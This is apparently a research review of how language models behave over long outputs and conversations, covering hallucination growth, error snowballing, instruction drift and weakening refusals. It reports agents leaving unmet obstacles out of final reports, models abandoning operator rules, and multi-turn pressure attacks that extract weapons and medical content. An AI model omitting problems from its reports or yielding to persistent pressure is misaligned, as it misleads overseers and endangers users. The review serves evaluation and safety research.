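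The automatic checker agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of a sample of claims. Its error rate of 10.7% is larger than the four-point decline it was used to measure. This doesn't matter if errors are equally common throughout an answer. But true claims about obscure details are harder to confirm online, so if those details come late, the measured decline will be larger than the real one.

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), by contrast, reports no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of answers by Llama-3.1-8B. Those answers contained up to 12 claims, whereas the biographies in the planted-error experiment below contained about 60. Results for fiction are also mixed. In *ConWriter* (2026), a study of consistency in generated stories, some models made fewer errors per unit of text in stories four times as long.

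Answer length also predicts errors on short factual questions. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of such questions, with example answers in the prompt. When a wrong answer was compared with a right one, the wrong answer was longer about 67% of the time for Llama and 69% for Mistral. This result compares whole answers, so it doesn't show where in an answer the error occurs. A model may also write more because it is unsure, in which case the extra length doesn't cause the error. The judge counted refusals as wrong, which could inflate these figures because a polite refusal is usually longer than a name or a date.

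### Snowballing

If errors do become more common, one possible reason is that early mistakes cause later ones. Muru Zhang and colleagues named this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) gives the example of a model that begins its answer to a yes/no question with "yes" and then tends to support that answer whether or not it is correct.

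The same paper reports that in a collection of texts by GPT-3, a wrong sentence made it more likely that later sentences were wrong too. But this pattern can arise even if no error causes another. Suppose half the texts are about famous people and have errors in 10% of sentences, and the other half are about obscure people and have errors in 50%. Even if the errors within each text are independent, 43% of the sentences after a wrong one will be wrong, against 24% of those after a correct one, because most wrong sentences come from the texts about obscure people.

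Zhao and colleagues addressed this problem in two ways. They first marked each claim in a biography as *x*ₜ = 0 if it had support and 1 if it did not, and calculated the autocorrelation

*r*ₖ = Σ (*x*ₜ − *x̄*)(*x*ₜ₊ₖ − *x̄*) / Σ (*x*ₜ − *x̄*)²,

where *x̄* is the average for that biography and *k* is the distance between two claims. Subtracting each biography's own average removes the difference between easy and hard subjects. The result was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero at greater distances, so errors had only a slight tendency to cluster.

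They then altered facts in the first sentence of each biography, such as moving Harrison Ford's date of birth by a year and a day, and had GPT-4o continue from there. These errors caused almost no later ones. Accuracy in the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but in the second it fell by only half a percentage point, and over all the sentences after the first it was slightly higher than in the unaltered biographies (91.2% against 90.8%).

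Summaries give a similar result. For *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), human annotators labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. The estimated chance that a sentence was unfaithful did not clearly depend on whether the sentence one, two, three or four places earlier was faithful. The share of unfaithful sentences ranged from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 32% for Qwen3-8B. Pooling such different models should make errors appear to cluster, as in the example of famous and obscure people, so the lack of a clear pattern is more convincing. But the summaries averaged only five sentences, so they can't show whether errors build up slowly over fifty.

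Better evidence for snowballing comes from tasks unlike prose. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks with only one correct long answer, such as the entries of a matrix. Models were more accurate early in an answer than late. When 15% of the preceding items were wrong, the next was correct only about half the time.

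To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, the researchers used a task in which the model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). They corrupted or corrected letters the model had already written, then had it produce the next letter again. Corrupting earlier letters made the next one less likely to be correct, and correcting them helped, but by a smaller amount. Errors anywhere in the answer had a larger effect than errors in the last ten letters alone.

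At a fixed level of earlier correctness, the chance of a correct letter also fell by 43 percentage points as the answer grew, with 95% of that fall in the first 67 letters. The intervention edited letters but did not vary length, so the evidence that length affects accuracy is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the edited letters.

Snowballing is therefore real in some tasks and nearly absent in others. It makes sense after a wrong "yes", because a false answer needs false reasons. A wrong birth date commits the rest of a biography to very little. The DNA task is harder to explain, since no letter depends on the one before it. Perhaps the model keeps its place in the input by matching it against what it has written, and loses its place when that text is wrong. (Self-conditioning in step-by-step tasks, a related effect, comes later.)

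A model can also repeat an earlier mistake. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, counted how many incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns. GPT-5 repeated 16 of 299 (5%). The newer GPT-5.2 made fewer incorrect references in the first turn but repeated more of them, 34 of 166 (20%).

### Running out of reliable material

Zhao and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o became less accurate in longer biographies mainly because it used up the facts it knew well. They first tested whether position alone made a difference. GPT-4o wrote a section of varying length on a person's early life, then 200 words on the person's career. The researchers measured accuracy only in the career section. Its position had almost no effect, as accuracy was 92.5% after about 100 words on early life and 92.3% after about 400.

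They then compared 400 words on a single topic with 400 words split equally between two topics, and combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. Splitting the answer raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points, for example from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life. The total length was the same, but the model needed fewer facts about each topic. This supports the researchers' explanation, although they could not directly observe which facts the model knew well. The experiments also covered only one model and answers of a few hundred words.

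*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in image descriptions by three older models, LLaVA 1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4. When describing 500 photographs, the models mentioned objects that were not there more often towards the end of a description. When the researchers cropped each image to about a third of its area, which left fewer real objects to describe, the invented objects appeared earlier. They also appeared earlier when the prompt already described part of the image and asked for other details, and earlier still with each extra sentence of description in the prompt.

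Zheng and colleagues argue that the errors are caused by context rather than length itself, because a model starts to guess when it runs out of things it can recognise. Cropping is the cleaner of the two tests, since adding sentences to the prompt also lengthens the context. Neither test rules out a separate effect of length, but both show that where errors appear depends on how much material the model has.

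This explanation suits biographies and image descriptions better than summaries. Short summaries also became less faithful at the end, even though an 8,000-token document contains ample material for 170 words. Context length can still matter, despite the stable accuracy of the career sections. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that most models invented answers about things absent from a set of documents more often as the documents grew longer. With 200,000 tokens of documents, every model tested at that length invented answers to more than 10% of such questions. However, that context was hundreds of times longer than the early-life sections, and the models had not written it.

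### Honesty and unreported obstacles

A model that gives a wrong date because it learned the wrong date is mistaken, not dishonest. Checking claims against Wikipedia or a source document can't distinguish error from dishonesty, so a test of honesty also needs evidence of what the model knew. Researchers could take each false claim from a long answer and ask the same model about it in a new conversation. If the model rejects a larger share of the false claims from later in the answer, that would indicate that it becomes more willing to write things it has reason to think untrue.

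Snowballed errors are an obvious place to look for dishonesty. Zhao and colleagues note that Muru Zhang's group found that models can recognise such errors, although that work used short questions. When a model gives a false reason for a wrong "yes" but would reject that reason if asked about it separately, this comes close to dishonesty. Still, the model may only be continuing the text in the way it began, with no intention to deceive.

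The record of an agent's run shows what information the model received. If a missing file blocks part of the work and the agent leaves this out of its final report, the record can show whether the agent had come across the problem. But a single omission rate for all runs can't show whether omissions become more common in longer runs. Measuring that would require separate omission rates by run length and by the number of steps between the problem and the final report.

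An agent can also leave an obstacle out of its final report for innocent reasons, such as compaction having removed it from the history. Evaluators therefore need to check that the obstacle was still in the context when the agent wrote the report. They could test whether the delay before the report affects whether the agent mentions the obstacle by placing the same missing file at the fifth or the fiftieth step of otherwise identical tasks.

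## Do models keep following instructions through long outputs and conversations?

Instruction drift means that a model follows a standing instruction, such as "never use bullet points", less reliably as an output or conversation gets longer. Researchers have found it in many models, but models follow some instructions for much longer than others. Drift can make a model safer or less safe.

### Instructions within one long output

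He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, asked models to write documents of 5 to 500 sections, such as a novel with 500 chapters. In some tasks, certain sections had to start with a given letter, include a given keyword and fit a given theme. Most models met these conditions in documents of up to 50 sections but did much worse in longer ones. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 got fewer sections right when asked for 500 than when asked for 200. In the 500-section task, 100 sections had conditions, and no model got more than 40 of them right.

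Much of this failure may come from sections that the models never wrote. They often stopped early or jumped from one of the first sections to the last. In a simpler task calling for 100 sections, DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 21 on average and GPT-4o mini wrote 7. If the 100 constrained sections were spread evenly through the 500, a model that met every condition but stopped after section 200 would score 40. To separate errors in the written sections from early stopping, evaluators would have to divide the number of correct sections at each position by the number written there.

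The researchers' remedy suggests that early stopping matters a great deal. The remedy prevents the model from ending the text before the last section, and makes the title of the next section more likely once the current one is long enough. On the simpler 100-section task, it raised the average output of Qwen2.5-7B from 445 words to 15,651, with no change in the judge's quality score. The model could evidently keep writing, but that task set no conditions on individual sections, so it doesn't show whether the model would meet such conditions.

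Many instructions specify a length. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, tested 26 models with requested lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. Most did reasonably well with short lengths but sharply worse beyond a certain point. When asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 scored below 60 out of 100. The researchers traced part of the problem to models' inability to tell how many words they had written. That would also make it hard to follow an instruction tied to a position, such as "repeat the warning every thousand words". The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may follow instructions for longer before they fail.

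### A rule for every function

Coding agents allow a cleaner test because code consists largely of functions (named blocks that each do one job), and a rule can apply to every function. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code. In most sessions, the agent started by reading an instruction file that required the comment "@tracked" at the beginning of each new or modified function. Agents without the file never wrote this comment in 1,669 functions, so its appearance in other sessions was a response to the instruction.

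McMillan put the functions in the order in which the agent had written them and fitted the model

log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* − 0.0578*n*,

where *p* is the probability that the *n*th function has the comment and *a* varies with the session and the task. Each further function multiplies the odds of compliance by 0.944, a cut of about 5.6%. An agent that began at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, would be at about 69% ten functions later.

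The actual decline was less regular. Much of it came in the first three or four functions, and it varied by task. The odds of compliance fell by about 17% per function when the agent built an analytics page and by 4.5% when it reorganised a sidebar, but showed no overall trend when it added a login system. Towards the end of a session, agents also wrote more page and layout files, in which compliance stayed high. In the analytics task's component files, which hold reusable parts of a page, compliance fell from 98% in the first three functions to 66% in functions 4 to 15 and 14% in functions 16 to 23, a larger fall than the average over all files shows.

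The study was designed to test four other factors: the length of the instruction file, the rule's place in it, the number of files, and a contradictory rule in another file. None of these had a detectable effect. Compliance was between 60% and 68% whether the file had 25 lines or 500. McMillan noticed the trend by position only during the analysis, so it needs an independent test, although it recurred in a second codebase and with a second model.

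### Drift between two chatbots

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early measurement of instruction-following over a conversation, in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight turns, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French or to sound joyful. At each turn, they replaced the user's message with a fixed question and scored the reply with a program, such as one that estimated the probability that it was in French.

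Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its system prompt, drifting significantly within eight turns. It also began to follow its conversation partner's system prompt, which it had never seen, apparently by picking up the partner's way of writing. The model is now several generations old, but the study established the term "drift" and the method of asking the same question at different turns.

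Two chatbots in conversation can influence each other, which makes it hard to attribute the drift to length. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved towards a style particular to that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, each moved the other towards its own style, but some had more influence than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a strong influence on its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The partner could therefore cause some of the drift in tests like Li and colleagues'. The partner's instruction can't explain all of it, since Llama 2 also drifted when its partner had no instruction.

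### Persistent Personas

Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model the same prepared user messages. They assigned each of seven models eight fictional characters in turn, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, and tested each model with no character as a baseline. The user messages were either interview questions about the character or ordinary requests, such as for recipes and travel plans.

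In a dialogue of 102 turns, the researchers inserted the test items at ten points, after 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102 turns. Each item had its own copy of the dialogue, so its history never included the answer to another item. They also generated every dialogue twice, with the messages in a different order each time, in case a particular message near one of these points caused the effect. The longest dialogues had 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, which fitted within every model's context window.

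The models became less faithful to their characters in knowledge, style and consistency, and did so faster when users made ordinary requests. On a personality questionnaire, their answers shifted from the character's traits towards those of the same model with no character. The number of word patterns that distinguished in-character replies from baseline replies fell by 41% between the first and last cuts. Larger models stayed closer to their characters, but still became less faithful to them.

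Results for other instructions were mixed. Models with a character at first answered general requests worse than the baseline did, but their answers improved over the interviews until they were as good as the baseline's. In the dialogues of ordinary requests, the quality of their answers rose and then fell, and the baseline also got worse in the later turns. Accuracy on the IFBench instructions fluctuated in the interviews and declined in the ordinary dialogues, though most of the changes were not statistically significant.

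Safety, by contrast, improved as the dialogue went on. Models with a character initially complied with more unsafe requests than the baseline, but their compliance fell towards the baseline rate. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire, answered a question about how to kill someone painfully at the start of the dialogue but refused after 102 turns. In the interviews, refusals of harmless requests also increased. The user messages contained no pressure to give up a refusal, and such pressure might have had a different effect.

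These results fit the idea that a model returns to its default behaviour when it stops following an instruction. Whether this drift is safer depends on the instruction. It reduces risk if the instruction makes the model more permissive than usual, as playing a villain does. But it would increase risk with an operator's rule against discussing a customer's account, which is stricter than the default. An evaluation therefore needs to measure the default behaviour too, as this one did with its baseline.

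### Prohibitions and requirements

Operators' safety rules are often prohibitions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compared prohibitions with requirements in 4,416 trials of 12 models. In each trial, the model helped investigate a fault in a web application. At turn 2, it read a policy with eight rules. Three required it to begin every response with "STATUS:", end it with an audit tag, and include the incident number INC-08453. The other five prohibited bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person, and the word "however".

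At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against all eight rules. The trials had three arms, which differed only in the tools available to the model:

- Arm A had just the three tools needed for the investigation.
- Arm B added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total.
- Arm C added descriptions of 20 monitoring tools instead, similar in length and structure but with no cloud or security content.

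A difference between arms A and B shows the effect of the added material. Arm C helps to show whether that effect comes from the amount of text or from its content. These are the shares of summaries that obeyed particular rules, with 30 trials behind nearly every figure:

| Model, rule and arm | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, no bullet points, A | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
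| Mistral Large 3, no bullet points, B | 50% | 53% | 37% | 43% | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3, no code blocks, A | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3, incident number, A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5, no bullet points, A | 60% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5, closing audit tag, A | 47% | 23% | 40% | 40% | 43% | 33% |
| Nemotron 120B, no bullet points, A | 77% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 50% | 63% |
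| Nemotron 120B, incident number, A | 37% | 83% | 77% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B, every rule, A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it included the incident number in every summary. An operator who checked only for the incident number would have missed the decline.

However, the results don't support a general rule that prohibitions fade and requirements last. Most of the decline was in compliance with the ban on bullet points, with a smaller decline in Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks. Compliance with the other three prohibitions mostly stayed at 90% or more. Qwen 3.5 often left out the required audit tag even at turn 5, and Nemotron included the incident number more often as the conversation went on. The policy also worded the bullet-point rule as both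 a requirement (use numbered lists only) and a prohibition (never use bullet points).

A model may keep following a requirement because each response that obeys it adds another example to the context. By turn 16, Mistral could copy the incident number from its own earlier responses. A prohibition such as "no bullet points" gives the model no visible pattern to copy when it is obeyed, and a response that breaks it adds a bad example. Gamage acknowledges that the trials can't separate this effect from other differences between requirements and prohibitions.

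Gemma 4 31B broke no rules in 178 trials without added tools, and broke one in only 2 of 185 trials with the cloud tools. Gamage could not establish why, but the result shows that long conversations do not always weaken compliance with rules of this kind, at least up to about 35,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini broke at least one rule in every trial from turn 5 onwards, so this measure could not have detected drift towards more failures in that model.

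### Tokens or turns?

Gamage also fitted a regression to separate the effects of tokens and turns. The number of tokens in the context predicted failure (*p* = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸), but the turn number did not (*p* = 0.78). This suggests that a few long turns could make failure as likely as many short ones would.

Comparing the arms complicates that conclusion. Gamage ran arm C on only two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The amount of text accounted for 38% of the extra failures from the cloud tools in Gemini and none of them in Llama, so most of the effect in both models came from the content of the descriptions. An effect of content could easily appear in the regression as an effect of length, because much of the variation in length came from arm B, where the added tokens always described cloud tools.

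Mistral's figures are also hard to explain by length alone. At turn 5, the added tools lowered obedience to the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50%. From turn 13 onwards, obedience was at least as high in arm B as in arm A, even though arm B's context was about 10,000 tokens longer. Something else about the conversation must have mattered by then, perhaps the model's own earlier bullet points.

The main limitation is that Gamage tested formatting rules as a proxy for security rules, such as never revealing a password. Gamage argues that both kinds require a model to withhold something it would otherwise write. But models tend to use bullet points, especially in summaries, and have no similar tendency to write out passwords. Safety training may also reinforce a rule about passwords, but it doesn't reinforce one about bullet points. Gamage proposes testing security rules directly in the next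 experiment. All the trials also used one script and one final request, so they provide little evidence about other conversations.

### Safe Turn Depth

To help operators decide how long a session can safely last, Gamage proposed a measure called Safe Turn Depth (STD). It is the turn at which obedience to a rule falls below 50% in arm B, estimated by drawing a straight line between tested turns:

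STD = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*c*₁ − 0.5) / (*c*₁ − *c*₂),

where *t*₁ is the last tested turn with obedience above 50%, *t*₂ is the first below it, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the rates at those turns. For Mistral Large 3 and the bullet-point rule, obedience was 53.3% at turn 10 and 36.7% at turn 13, which gives 10.6. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.0 to 16.7 turns, so the estimate is very rough.

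The published values for two other models show how the measure can mislead. Qwen 3.5 has a reported STD of 7.1, but its obedience in arm B was only 10% at turn 5, the earliest turn tested. The value of 7.1 matches the rates in arm A. Nemotron has a reported STD of more than 25, which makes it look safer than Mistral, but its obedience in arm B was never above 43%, so it was already below half at the first turn tested. An STD should be reported with the obedience rate at the first tested turn, and a model that starts below the threshold should have no STD.

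A threshold of 50% is also too low for most purposes. An operator who needs a rule to hold in 99% of responses could use the same formula with 0.99 in place of 0.5, but would need far more than 30 trials at each turn to estimate rates that high. And if tokens matter more than turns, the limit should be stated in tokens. Gamage puts Mistral's limit at about 15,000 tokens.

### The Assistant Axis

Models can also drift when they have no special instruction to follow. Developers train chatbots to behave as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three models moved from that default character. They recorded each model's activations while it played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and while it behaved normally. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for normal behaviour to get a direction in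 the model's activations, the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how closely the model's internal state resembles its usual one.

The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened whichever model played the user.

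The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. Lu and colleagues conclude that a reply's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on the model's earlier position. But the users' messages also changed as the conversations developed, so a reply at turn 15 may differ from one at turn 2 because it answers a different kind of message. Sending the same message at both turns would show whether the length of the conversation has an effect of its own.

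This may explain why the characters in *Persistent Personas* faded faster when users made ordinary requests. A recipe request is the sort of bounded task that kept models near the assistant end of the axis, whereas an interview question encourages the model to stay in character.

To test whether moving along the axis affects safety, Lu and colleagues had models answer an unrelated question in a given role, then asked them for something harmful. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, as models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, even though the two roles were at similar distances from the assistant.

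The researchers also tried to prevent the drift by limiting how far the activations could move, a method they call activation capping. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* the Assistant Axis, the method replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0),

where τ is the lowest position allowed. Above τ nothing changes, and below it the formula moves the activations back to τ. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% when a prompt tried to obtain them by assigning a role, with no loss of performance on four tests of ability. That test covered prompts designed to cause harm. For gradual drift the evidence consists of individual conversations, including one in which Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts in a simulated user, and capping reduced the harm.

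### Why instructions lose their effect

Researchers most often attribute lapses in instruction-following to attention decay, in which a model gives less weight to an instruction as more text follows it. Li and colleagues calculated the share of attention that went to the system prompt by adding up the attention weights on its tokens. In one attention head of Llama 2 7B, this share stayed almost level during each reply and dropped between turns. If attention had spread evenly over the growing text, the share would also have fallen within replies.

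They then forced the model to attend more to its system prompt, replacing π with π*ᵏ* for some *k* between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes 32%. This made Llama 2 70B follow the prompt more closely but lowered its accuracy on a test of general knowledge. The experiment doesn't show that attention decay caused the drift, because extra attention to an instruction might improve obedience whatever the cause. He and colleagues saw a related pattern within one output. In Qwen2.5-3B, attention to the instructions rose at the start of each section for about 1,500 tokens, then fell almost to zero as the model stopped following them. They describe this evidence as correlational.

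Evidence from *DIAL* (2026) suggests that an instruction's distance from the current reply doesn't fully explain why models follow it less well later in a conversation. Its method pushes the model towards a chosen concept equally strongly at every token, so the push is no further away at turn 10 than at turn 1. The model still did worse from turn 2 to turn 10 than when it received the same requests alone. It had been trained only on single replies, and training on longer contexts reduced the drop. However, a related version, which received the concept as a line of text in the first turn, lost it from turn 2 even after the same training.

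A model can also break a rule it still remembers. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) presents a benchmark in which models develop a research proposal over several turns under fixed constraints, then have to restate those constraints at the end. The main measure counts runs in which the model restates the constraints accurately but its proposal breaks at least one. The user only writes "Continue" in some runs and presses for changes in others, which makes it possible to separate the effect of pressure from that of extra turns.

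A model can recall a rule and still break it, so asking it at turn 50 what its instructions are tests its memory and doesn't show whether it still follows them. To test for drift in behaviour, evaluators have to give the model a task in which it could break a rule, without reminding it of that rule.

No single cause explains all these results. Attention decay is a plausible reason for models to stop following an instruction given at the start of a long conversation, but it can't explain why Nemotron became better at including the incident number. Copying from earlier replies can explain that improvement, but not the effect of topic on the Assistant Axis, where the latest message seems to matter most. Several causes can also act at once, since each new message adds distance from the instruction and may change how the model writes.

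### Repeating the instruction

If models follow an instruction less closely as it gets further back in the conversation, repeating it should help. Li and colleagues compared repeating the system prompt before user messages with forcing the model to attend to the original prompt. When both methods reduced general accuracy by similar amounts, repetition worked better in later turns but worse in early ones. Repetition also used up much of Llama 2's 4,096-token context window, though context length is much less of a constraint now.

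*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on recent models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, or 14 turns as this report counts them. After every two turns, four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. A falling score meant the model was losing the character.

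| Text inserted during the conversation | First score | Last score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full description of the character, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Correction of specific behaviour, up to five times | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every method slowed the drift without stopping it. Repeating the full description worked somewhat better than inserting a reminder to follow it. Inserting the text only after the score had dropped was no better overall than inserting it on a fixed schedule, with reductions of 27% for the reminder and 38% for the full description.

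The percentages cover only the period after turn 4, when the inserted text could first have an effect. Over the whole conversation, specific corrections reduced the loss by 61%, from 19.9 points to 7.7. In conversations without inserted text, the fitted trend implies that about 8 of the 20 points were lost between the first and second ratings. This early loss matters because many real conversations end after about three turns, before a later reminder could help.

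Specific corrections also had an advantage over the other methods. The separate model that wrote them was given the student's score on each item of the same rating scale that the researchers used to judge success. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to the behaviours on that scale. Another weakness of the setting is that a student who has finished describing a difficult lesson may show fewer symptoms simply because the conversation has moved on.

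Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions before a model reaches its Safe Turn Depth, but none of the three arms did this, so the benefit of repeating prohibitions is unknown. Another reason to repeat rules to agents is that compaction can remove the rules from their context.

Repeating an instruction may also help only briefly. Leins and colleagues kept the inserted text in the context for only one reply. When they inserted the full description on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points between ratings if the text had been inserted, and fell by 5.2 if it had not. The 5.2-point fall includes the steep early decline, so the true difference is probably smaller. Even so, an evaluator who tests a model only right after a reminder will overestimate how well it follows the instruction during the rest of the conversation.

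## Do refusals weaken as a conversation continues?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests whatever the system prompt contains, so refusals needn't fade the way a standing instruction does. In *Persistent Personas*, refusals even became more common as the dialogue went on, but the users never pressed for anything the model had refused. Most of the drops in refusal rates that researchers have measured come from conversations in which the user repeats a refused request, rewords it or insists that it is harmless.

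To show that length alone makes a model less careful in an ordinary long conversation, researchers have to compare the rates of unsafe replies at different turns. A user who keeps pressing gets many attempts, and some may succeed even if the model is as careful at the end as at the start. Suppose a model gives an unsafe reply to 4% of requests, independently each time. After 51 requests, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 1 − 0.96⁵¹, or about 88%, although the model's refusals have not weakened.

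### Users in distress

Outside deliberate attacks, the best-known warning about long conversations is OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The statement is good evidence that OpenAI had seen the problem, but the company published no failure rates and did not specify how many messages it meant.

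OpenAI has since reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but gives no starting rates. If 50% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. None of these figures is broken down by turn.

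The 2026 tests also measured something slightly different from the weakening that OpenAI described a year earlier. They used conversations in which the risk becomes clear only gradually, because earlier messages change the meaning of an ordinary-looking request. A model that used this growing evidence well would become more cautious. An unsafe reply late in such a conversation may therefore mean that the model failed to use the earlier evidence, even if it remained just as likely to refuse an obviously dangerous request.

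A user can start a new chat, which resets the turn depth to zero and removes earlier warning signs from the context. OpenAI addresses this by keeping short notes on serious safety concerns for a limited time and supplying them to the model in later conversations.

Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a much larger test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model versions and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The conversations contained over a million messages, an average of around 20 messages, or ten turns, each. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, the range was 69% to 82%.

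Results from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to current models, at least for this behaviour. But Transluce could test the older models only through the developers' APIs, and the chat apps that most people used may have had other safeguards. The percentages also cover whole conversations, so they don't show at which turn a model first reinforced a delusion.

### Fifty turns of pressure

Studies of multi-turn attacks generally stop once an attack works, often in fewer than five turns. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) ran much longer conversations and scored every reply, including those after the first unsafe one. They tested three models with downloadable weights on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing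 the request. Llama Guard 4, Meta's model for classifying text as safe or unsafe, labelled each reply.

In this study, depth is a message's position in the conversation, counted from the original request at depth 0. The model's replies have odd depths, and the simulated user's later messages have even depths. Depth 11 is therefore the model's sixth reply, at a turn depth of 5, and depth 101 is its 51st reply, at a turn depth of 50.

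The researchers used two procedures. Up to depth 11, they generated two versions of every message, which produced a branching tree of 2,048 conversations, and repeated this ten times for each model and request. The number of branches soon becomes unmanageable, so for the longer test they ran 2,500 conversations without branches for each model and request. These are the shares of replies that Llama Guard labelled safe:

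| Model and request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Averaged over the six rows, the safe share fell from 96% to 49% in the first five turns, or roughly nine percentage points per turn. It then fell to about 31% over the next 45 turns, or less than half a point per turn. Very few real conversations last 50 turns, but the fall began around the model's second reply.

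The starting rates are less precise than the later ones because each model and request has only 20 first replies, two from each of ten trees. A rate of 85% is therefore 17 out of 20. The paper gives the same starting rates for the longer test. But the falls are far too large for this imprecision to explain.

A more serious possibility is that the simulated user became better at pressing the model. Salmani and Lewis checked this by having Llama Guard label the user's messages as well. The share labelled safe generally rose during the conversation. After a depth of 30 to 40, it was often near or above half, while the model's replies became even less safe. If the model had responded only to the latest message, milder messages should have led to safer replies. The researchers take this as a sign that the history matters. Earlier requests, partial concessions and unsafe replies remain in the context,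 where they may make further compliance more likely.

This is a reasonable argument against one explanation, that the user's messages became more openly harmful, but it doesn't show that the messages became less effective. Once a model has begun to help, a message such as "what comes next?" looks harmless by itself but asks for more of the same. Salmani and Lewis make a similar point, and they don't claim that conversation length alone caused the decline. Sending the original request again at several points in the conversation would give a better comparison.

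The study also used only two requests, so it can show that a large decline is possible but not how common one is across harmful requests. No person checked the labels, and the researchers note that harmful text in a conversation may influence a judge that reads the whole conversation. Llama Guard might then label a late reply unsafe even if it would have passed the same reply at the start. Because each model played its own attacker, the differences between models in the table partly reflect how persistent each one was as a user.

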